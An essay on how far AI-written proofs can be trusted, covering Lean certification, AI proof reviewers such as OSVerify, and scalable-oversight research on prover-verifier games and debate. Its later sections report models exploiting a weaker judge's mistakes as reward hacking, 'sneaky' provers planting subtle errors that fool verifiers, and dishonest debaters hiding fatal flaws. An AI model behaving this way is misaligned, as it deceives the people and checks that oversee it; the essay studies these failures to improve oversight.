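Finding out what Alpöge's proof proves takes minutes, because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it long before. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted an exported copy of the proof that could not run any hidden instructions. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the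 University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out placeholders and added assumptions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft of a human proof of the same hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft was less than a two-hundredth as long as the written versions of Alpöge's proof, but it would have been far harder to trust.

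The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that a formal proof can pass a mechanical check without doing what a proof is for. In their view, a proof gives reasons to believe a theorem that don't rest on anyone's word, and one person can in principle check all of it alone. They say a proof can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas, which a mechanical check doesn't require. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman similarly writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself.

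Running a checker is different from taking somebody's word. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the tests, and a determined sceptic could write a new checker. That still means trusting a machine, but someone who reads a 129-page proof has to trust their own attention throughout. Most mathematicians who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have never read the proof, so their belief rests on testimony far more than Rubinstein's belief in the Riemann hypothesis does. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a certificate too. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes Anthropic's Lean proof, which follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor.

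Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, draws a comparison with chess. Anyone can train a program that beats a grandmaster, but nobody can find its insights by looking at its numbers. Such a program shows that a machine can win, but we learn little about chess from it. The Lean proof likewise settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which matters because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and now hold without that assumption.

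De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than this. Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but wrote that they "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that distilling its ideas would take years. Part of that work was done five days after the release, on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000. The shorter version passed all six kernels that Rubinstein ran. An explanation for human readers is further off. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

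## AI systems as proof reviewers

Most mathematics has no Lean version, and writing one for every paper would be slow and expensive. The alternative is an AI reviewer, one or more language models that read the proof in ordinary prose and look for errors. This takes hours instead of weeks, but the reviewer may be as unreliable as the model that wrote the proof. For example, most of the answers to Erdős problems that Aletheia's own verifier accepted were fundamentally flawed.

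A reviewer can pass a wrong proof or reject a right one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separately measure the share of wrong proofs that a reviewer rejects, which should be high, and the share of right proofs that it rejects, which should be low. Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Of the 94 research-level solutions in their main test, 59 are wrong, so a reviewer that rejected everything would be 63% accurate but useless. They therefore limit the share of right proofs rejected, usually to 5%, and measure the highest share of wrong proofs the reviewer can reject within that limit.

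### Searching for errors and judging them

Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, a four-step system based on the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding it.

1. A model cuts the proof into two consecutive parts, then cuts each part in two again unless it is already too small to divide. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. The model looks for errors in each piece, with the problem and the full proof still in view. Its instructions tell it to quote the faulty text, explain why it fails and say what depends on it.
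3. A second agent, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any single error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

In the proof that all horses are the same colour, the first agent might object that line 5 relies on middle horses, which don't exist when *n* = 1. It might also object that line 2 doesn't explain how to number the horses. A good validator would dismiss the second objection but call the first a substantial error, which would be enough to reject the proof.

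Because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof, a careless validator would reject many correct proofs. If a correct proof receives 20 mistaken objections, and the validator has an independent 2% chance of confirming each, it has a 33% chance of confirming at least one. Nie and colleagues therefore also trained a version of the validator on 1,687 labelled examples, none of them from First Proof, rewarding it for distinguishing substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones.

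They also tested whether judging a named error is easier than judging a whole proof. When a model voted on whole proofs, a wrong proof drew more votes for rejection than a right one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the same model voted on single proposed errors, a substantial error drew more votes than a harmless one about 90% of the time. However, GPT-6 Astra decided which errors counted as substantial, so the 90% figure partly measures how well two models agree.

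### Results on First Proof solutions

The 94 solutions answer the 20 problems in First Proof's first two batches, and human experts have judged each one. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak reviewer, gpt-oss-120b, that could not reliably solve the problems itself. It had no reference solutions and no access to Lean. Under the 5% limit, it could reject at most one of the 35 correct proofs.

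The first column of figures comes from the paper. The other two are calculated from it, assuming that every method except the single judge rejects one correct proof.

| Method | Wrong proofs rejected | Wrong proofs that pass, out of 59 | Share of passing proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 59 | 37% |
| Voting by 16 judges | 35.9% | 37.8 | 47% |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 24.8 | 58% |
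| OSVerify, trained validator | 62.3% | 22.2 | 60% |

The single judge scored zero because it rejected more than the 5% of correct proofs that the limit allowed. It answers only yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust, and the only way to stay within the limit was to ignore its answers and accept every proof. With a limit of 10%, it rejected 43.3% of the wrong proofs.

With the trained validator, a specialist would read about 56 proofs instead of 94 and lose one right proof. About 60% of the 56 would be right, up from 37%. The number of proofs to read for each right one would fall from 2.7 to 1.7. In general,

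proofs read per right proof = 1 + (wrong proofs that pass ÷ right proofs that pass)

A filter helps more when correct proofs are rare, but it also leaves readers more work. Suppose that only 6.5% of the proofs were correct, the share of useful answers in the Aletheia study. About 85% of the proofs that passed an equally good filter would still be wrong, so readers would have to read between six and seven for each correct one.

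There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. People wrote 17 of the 94 solutions. If these are First Proof's own answers, they are presumably all correct and make up about half of the 35 correct proofs, so the test gives less evidence about how often OSVerify rejects correct AI proofs. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same solutions they report results on, which someone checking new proofs couldn't do.

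They did choose the threshold in advance for a test on proofs from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. With the threshold set to meet the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and two of 50 right ones. Voting rejected no proofs at all. Some right proofs in the earlier sample had drawn unanimous votes for rejection, so even unanimity was not a safe threshold. OSVerify's advantage therefore seems real, at least on contest problems.

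### Errors that other AI reviewers missed

Nie and colleagues switched to stronger models to check research papers. They ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions all still held after revision.

The result suggests that repairable mistakes are common in such manuscripts, and that OpenAI's 17 withdrawals and revisions in the first days after its October release were only a small part of what careful checking would find. It is much weaker evidence about fatal errors, because if one in ten of these manuscripts had a fatal error, a sample of eleven would still contain none about 31% of the time. The paper also does not report how many false alarms the experts had to read for the eleven manuscripts.

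In *On The Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe how they obtained a proof of the Manin constant conjecture with ChatGPT and other AI tools. The conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years, says that a number attached to certain elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. Chi ran 12 separate checks of a draft with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found a false claim that affected three places in the proof and suggested fixes.

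The false claim was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers. The *p*-adic numbers are a much larger number system than the rationals, so an equation for such a curve can have irrational coefficients, and a series computed from it normally will too. The error is easy to miss because most of the paper concerns curves over the rationals.

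Liu reports that OSVerify also found fatal errors in a manuscript on a 2022 conjecture by Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro had drafted the proof and another AI system had reviewed it before OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that broke the repaired proof.

Shurui Liu is an author of the OSVerify paper, the Manin paper and the notes that describe the Kamnitzer case, so these tests are not independent. People who build a tool are also more likely to write about cases where it outperformed other tools than cases where it did worse. The cases show that a series of AI reviews can all miss errors in a proof, but not how often OSVerify would catch what the others miss.

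### Why twelve checks can count as one

If the 12 checks of the Manin draft had been independent, and each had a 50% chance of finding the error, the chance of all 12 missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. But checks by similar models aren't independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and tend to accept the same arguments. If a model accepts a false step because it resembles a true one, asking it again will usually get the same answer.

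Clean reports from AI reviewers are much weaker evidence that a proof is correct if the reviewers all miss the same errors. Suppose that a draft has a 50% chance of containing an error, and that the reviewers never raise false alarms. If each check independently has a 50% chance of finding an error, 12 clean reports reduce the chance of an error to about 0.02%. Now suppose that none of the reviewers can detect half of all errors, and that each check independently has a 50% chance of finding any other error. After 12 clean reports, the chance of an error is still about 33%, almost all of it from errors the reviewers can't detect.

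The voting results are consistent with this. When the number of votes rose from 16 to 64, the share of wrong First Proof solutions rejected stayed at 35.6%, and the share of wrong Putnam proofs rejected fell slightly, from 41.4% to 39.7%. Extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often a model rejects a proof. If it rejects a particular correct proof in 70% of its readings and a particular wrong one in 40%, the wrong proof will still rank higher after a thousand more readings.

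Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both missed the error in the Manin draft, so using models from different companies didn't help. An older OpenAI model found the error when OSVerify had it search the proof piece by piece. This is only one case, but it suggests that changing how a model searches may help more than repeating the same request or switching to a newer model.

A proof from a careful AI system has often passed a check by a similar model before anyone else sees it. The errors left after that check are mostly ones that such models miss, so another ordinary check will probably find fewer errors than the model's usual success rate suggests.

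### Error rates in human papers

Mistakes in all eleven preprints are less alarming given that human papers contain many mistakes too. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes significant errors by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which went unnoticed for many years after publication. Brent also found an error in a refereed paper that had led at least one later author to make further errors.

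AI reviewers can now look for such errors in bulk. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a study of papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol picked out the papers' main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, the study classified the findings by severity.

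| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case, where the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, where a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Major errors turned up in 39 papers from the first period and two from the second. If the true rate had stayed the same, there would be about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, so the fall is probably real. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may find it harder to spot errors in such arguments. The counts alone aren't enough to tell whether the papers improved or their errors became harder to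 detect.

They also leave out flawed proofs of true theorems, because a counterexample can only refute a false theorem. In First Proof's 5C, ChatGPT dropped the word "almost" and failed to prove a true statement, so a search for counterexamples would have found nothing wrong with the result. Since most flawed proofs seem to have true conclusions, the share of arXiv papers with a seriously flawed proof could be well above 6%. However, Gehrunger describes the major errors as reported by the model, and human experts may not have confirmed them all.

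Experience on a smaller scale suggests that people can trust many of these reports. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. One was his own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem misdescribed certain kernels. A co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. In some of the other papers, the AI found counterexamples to stated theorems.

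Five correct flags are encouraging but weak evidence that the AI's flags are reliable, because even if only 55% of them were correct, five in a row would be correct about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

None of this gives a fair comparison between human and AI proofs yet. In First Proof's second batch, 22 of 39 AI solutions failed, but that rate isn't directly comparable with the 6%, because experts read every proof and the systems had to attempt problems chosen in advance. A human author who can't solve a problem usually posts nothing. The eleven OpenAI preprints had mistakes that didn't invalidate the main conclusions, and many of those might count as minor in Gehrunger's table, along with the errors in 30% of the older arXiv papers. OSVerify also examined whole proofs, so it could find mistakes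 that a search for counterexamples to the main theorems would miss.

A fair test would run the same reviewer on human and AI papers in the same field and have experts confirm its findings on one scale. It would also need to measure how many errors the reviewer misses in each group, for example by inserting known errors into both. If the reviewer missed more errors in the AI papers, those papers would contain more errors than the human ones even if it found the same number in both. The human papers would have to be fairly old, because over a quarter of the arXiv papers from August and September 2026 acknowledge using AI.

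### The missing overbar

AI and human reviewers can also report errors that aren't there. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of "Ten Advances", a collection of results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. No confirmed error in a main result remains in those assessments. But an early audit had reported an apparent one in Chapter 6, which concerns how the chance of winning every round of a game changes as players play more rounds at once.

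The disputed condition involved the average probability of losing a round, given that the players win a certain set of other rounds. The manuscript represented losing with the symbol for winning and a bar over it. The bar disappeared when software extracted the text from the PDF, so the extracted formula referred to the probability of winning.

The bar matters because it makes the condition about losing rather than winning. Suppose the average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds is above 10%. Then at least one of those rounds has a chance of loss above 10%, and requiring a win there as well cuts the probability of winning everything so far by more than a tenth. Repeating this step keeps shrinking the probability. Without the bar, the condition is only that the average chance of winning is above 10%. Players who win every round meet that condition, and their probability of winning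 everything stays at 100%.

The objection was therefore reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had a counterexample. The auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Sienicki and Sienicki don't attribute the objection to an AI system, but any reviewer that works from extracted text can make this mistake. OSVerify's second agent wouldn't catch it, because it reads the same text as the first and would be just as likely to accept the objection. False alarms can be correlated too, so 16 votes based on the same damaged formula are no more reliable than one.

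Because all ten results had Lean versions, the objection was unlikely to overturn the theorem. It could still have exposed an error in the written proof, so somebody had to check the text.

### Whether the reviewer needs a reviewer

A language model can write a referee's report as fluently as a proof. If the report only says that the proof is correct, the reader has two confident texts and no quick way to check either. Nothing in the 12 clean reports on the Manin draft indicated that the reviewers had missed anything.

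A specific objection is different because the reader can test it, however well or badly it is written. Hard2Verify, another of the collections that Nie and colleagues used, includes a solution to a puzzle about dividing a rectangle into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. Expert annotators had accepted the solution despite its false claim that every cut inside the rectangle must run all the way across. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half in two with a vertical line, that line stops in the middle of the square. The puzzle allows this because only two of the three pieces have a corner there. Finding this counterexample takes some thought, but anyone can check it with a pencil. When the researchers rechecked the 42 solutions that the annotators had marked correct throughout, they decided that five were wrong.

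Castillo-Ramirez makes the same point about research papers. If someone claims that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, he can check it in minutes, but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

In the First Proof results, rejections were much more informative than passes. With the trained validator, OSVerify rejected 62.3% of the wrong proofs and at most one of the 35 right ones, so rejections were more than 20 times as common among wrong proofs as among right ones. Passes were only about 2.6 times as common among right proofs as among wrong ones. A stronger model would presumably make a pass more informative, but these figures give no reason to treat a pass as a guarantee that a proof is correct.

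Some objections still take a lot of work to settle. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two assessments of Chapter 8 of "Ten Advances", neither of which found an error. One recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major revisions, on the grounds that several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", neither disproved nor fully verified. An AI reviewer could make a similar complaint about the gaps in almost any proof, and a specialist would then have to settle it.

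A pass also loses its value once authors use the same reviewer before they publish. If an author keeps revising a proof until OSVerify accepts it, the proof will almost certainly pass again when a reader runs OSVerify in the same way, whether the author fixed the errors or only reworded them. To learn anything new, the reader has to search for errors in a way the author hasn't tried, as Liu did with the Manin draft.

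## What this means for human oversight of reasoning beyond our own

A reader who runs an AI reviewer on an AI-written proof is using one model to supervise another. AI safety researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI work that people could not do or fully check themselves. Oversight matters most during training, when developers reward a model for outputs that people approve. If people approve work that only looks right, training will produce more of it.

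Mathematics is a favourable place to test such methods, because its claims are exact and experts can usually settle whether a step is wrong. Klowden and Tao, who call mathematics a "sandbox" for studying AI, recall that Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, which was very far from what other mathematicians believed. His argument had a subtle flaw, and he readily acknowledged it and withdrew the claim. Disputes about economic policy rarely end that way. If people can't reliably supervise AI reasoning in mathematics, they will probably find it harder elsewhere. Success in mathematics would be weaker evidence about other subjects, since they lack its advantages.

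### The argument and its weak points

The worry about AI proofs is one case of a more general argument.

1. People supervise an AI system's reasoning mainly by reading it.
2. Readers with limited time rely on signals that tell them where to look.
3. Training a model on readers' approval weakens those signals.
4. Checking everything takes too long, or is beyond the reader.
5. Most subjects have no formal checker like Lean.

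Therefore a reader's approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is right, and a poor reward to train on.

One objection to the first premise is that people can supervise an AI system without reading its reasoning. They can run a program it wrote, compare its answer with a known one, or wait to see whether its forecast comes true. The objection succeeds where such tests are quick and easy. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and people have to make many decisions before they can know the outcome, when they have little besides the reasoning to judge by.

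The second premise is doubtful for short texts, because experts can read them line by line, as the mathematicians in the eye-tracking studies did. But someone reviewing a 166-page paper or 700 manuscripts has to choose which parts to read closely.

The third premise is the most disputed. The dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that it holds only when graders can't tell whether an answer is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence from mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose at first, but then the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. People may make different mistakes from an AI judge, but the same thing could happen with any judge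 whose mistakes follow a pattern.

One reply to the fourth premise is that readers don't need to check everything if somebody shows them the step in dispute, which is the idea behind debate. Another is that people often have time to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, so the other 54% spend a quarter or less. The premise applies more to long or very difficult arguments, and to large numbers of arguments, than to everyday use.

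The fifth premise is largely right, although many subjects have partial checkers. Programmers run tests, engineers run simulations, and an author can put the mathematical parts of a larger argument into Lean. But these tools don't check whether the calculation matches the world, such as whether a simulated bridge resembles the real one, which is often what people disagree about.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion applies only to readers without help. Researchers have proposed helping them either by making the reasoning easier to check or by adding an opponent who looks for mistakes in it.

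### Training models to write checkable solutions

Rewarding correct answers alone can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI this way on grade-school mathematics problems. The model became much better at solving them, but started solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People judging the solutions under time pressure became slower and less accurate.

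Their remedy was to train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check.

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, on problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
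3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and the process starts again.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds per solution, without scratch paper or a calculator, and collected 15,983 judgments. As training went on, the judges assessed the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and correct much more often, though not as often as those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

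The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to see. In one late solution, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Every other calculation is correct. In a pilot study, human judges caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds. But there were only ten judges, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

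The size of the verifier mattered. Training worked when the verifier's own training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but the failure with the smallest verifier is a warning for human readers. If a reader is too far behind the model, writing for that reader may stop working.

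The method also needs problems with known answers, which supervisors lack when they most need help. And spending 45 seconds on a school problem is very different from spending a week on a research paper.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver stays fixed, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The project left studies with human readers for later. A translation could also hide the traces of where the solver had trouble, which Tao wants to keep.

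### Debate between models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to argue against each other. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. They hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. To expose the false proof that all horses are the same colour, for example, an opponent would only have to say "try two horses".

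A debate between two models can reduce a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a long change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a code library. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

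Two experiments in October 2026 tested how well people judge such debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, which had 507 participants without relevant expertise. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Some participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers.

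| What people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The claim debated | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| The claim debated, by weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| A related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| The claim argued by a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first two improvements are statistically significant. The first is also less impressive than it looks, because the group did worse than chance before the debate. The researchers had deliberately included many people who started with a false belief about the topic. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The people with a single adviser started at 51%, so they could not have improved by guessing. Still, the debate seems to have done more than confuse people, since accuracy reached 57.6%, and the group vote did better than that.

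The other experiment found that surface signals affect debates too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to keep returning to an early impression, while leaving the evidence almost unchanged. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

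Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary jargon may have less effect than their results suggest. However, training a model to win debates would also favor whatever sways its judges.

AI judges have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second said whether it agreed, and a weaker third model judged the answer. Adding the second model, the critic, helped in three of five combinations of models, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's argument instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument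 made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from a single specific objection, much as it did for the AI reviewers of proofs.

Kenton and colleagues went further and used debate to set the reward in training. They returned to the set-up in which the model had learned to exploit its judge, and had the model act as a critic as well as a solver. It earned reward for a solution when the judge accepted it, and for a criticism when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed close to their initial accuracy for much longer than without the critic. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but it also kept accuracy from falling afterwards. This matters because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

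An important limitation of this experiment for proofs is that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. A flawed proof of a true theorem should therefore win, and most flawed proofs seem to be of true theorems.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also relies on the opponent being able to find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They had run debates between people about physics problems, with human judges.

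In their simplest illustration, a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* always leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, although tests show that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest debater knows this but would have to factor the number to say which one. A judge who picks a range at random has a 0.1% chance of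 picking the false claim, and even then might not recognize that it is false.

In this case the honest debater could explain the primality test instead, and Barnes and Christiano don't think the example would defeat debate in practice. The physics debates worried them more, because the bad arguments looked like good ones. A debater builds such a bad argument from many supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true. But the debater doesn't know which are false either, so there is no evasive answer for an opponent to notice.

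Honest arguments can be just as long. The researchers wrote out less than half of some honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be 99% sure of a single claim. So in both cases the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step checks out. One side says it is sound, and the other says it probably has an error somewhere. Someone reading a long AI proof without a Lean version is in the same position if an AI reviewer says only that an error is likely.

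### Putting probabilities on each claim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate between two models. The prover defends an answer. Its opponent, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true, but doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. The prover breaks the question into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each claim.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
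4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns reward by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example of the 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each range a 0.1% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is badly wrong, and its dishonest argument earns almost nothing.

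The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to do well only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is fairly small.

Suppose that 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Most of the studies still support the drug unless at least ten of the 40 are flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that *ρ* is 4 here, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. A proof with 400 steps, all of them necessary, has a *ρ* of 400. If each step has a 0.25% chance of being false, and two are never false together, the proof is certain to contain a false step. This kind of debate would therefore be little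 better than picking steps at random, so the researchers suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for less exact ones.

These results are theorems about idealized debaters, and the paper has no training experiment. The theorem also lets the estimator use more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows quickly with the number of claims per round. Going from five claims to ten multiplies that bound by about 65,000, so in general the prover would have to split a question into a few claims at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

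### Rejecting correct work

A reader who has learned to distrust polished AI text can make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. Mathematicians have already made this mistake with each other's work. Klowden and Tao note that surprising claims meet heavy scepticism even when the argument is correct line by line, and that AI can produce proofs that are strange but valid.

AI judges can make this mistake too. When Kenton and colleagues first tried debate training, they set no limit on the length of the criticism. The critic wrote more and more, and soon won almost every time. The model had been solving nearly two-thirds of the problems when training began, so the judge was probably rejecting many correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

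Elasky and colleagues argue that rejecting right answers does less harm in training than accepting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Their argument is reasonable if mistaken rejections fall evenly on all kinds of work. In the invented example below, readers are harsher on an unfamiliar method, and each accepted solution earns a reward of 1.

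| | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are right | 60% | 80% |
| Right solutions that readers accept | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong solutions that readers accept | 40% | 10% |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Training would steer the model away from the unfamiliar method, even though that method is right more often. If readers instead accepted 70% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones whatever the method, the average reward would be 0.60 for the unfamiliar method and 0.50 for the familiar one. Readers can therefore be quite strict without steering the model away from the more accurate method, as long as they are equally strict with every method.

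An author whose correct proof is rejected can send it to somebody else, but a model that loses reward for a valid method will gradually stop using it. Letting graders answer "undecided" and leaving those cases out of the reward would help, because a rejection would then count only when the grader can name a false step.

Researchers can also overlook mistaken rejections because of how they count failures. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists, all with PhDs, assessed 280 runs of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each had been set up. A run failed if the approved output had a critical defect. If the human in charge stopped a run because of a design flaw, the researchers counted it as a success. This measure makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from getting out, but it can't show on its own whether the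 human was careful or only suspicious, because a sound run stopped by mistake wouldn't count as a failed output either.

### A flood wall instead of a theorem

Suppose a town asks a language model whether to raise its flood wall by a metre. The model writes a 90-page report that advises against it. The report estimates the worst flood to expect in a century, simulates the river, and compares the cost of raising the wall with the damage a flood would do.

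Now suppose that engineers tested the river simulation only for flows of up to 800 cubic metres per second, and that the report uses it for a flood of 1,200. The report cites the simulation correctly, but the tests don't cover a flood that large. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in First Proof's 5C when it dropped the word "almost". A town councillor would probably not notice the mistake, however carefully the report was written, but an engineer who opened the source would.

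Much of what helped with checking proofs should therefore help with checking other reasoning beyond our own. Readers can decide in advance which step ought to be hard, open the sources it relies on, and take a specific objection more seriously than a general verdict. They should also expect several similar models to miss the same error. The detective stories suggest that presentation also sways how people judge reasoning outside mathematics, at least when they are not experts.

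The failure rates apply only to the systems and problems on which they were measured. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of AI agents do research in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and found no major scientific error in the part of the work they had checked. They estimated that a full review would take them months.

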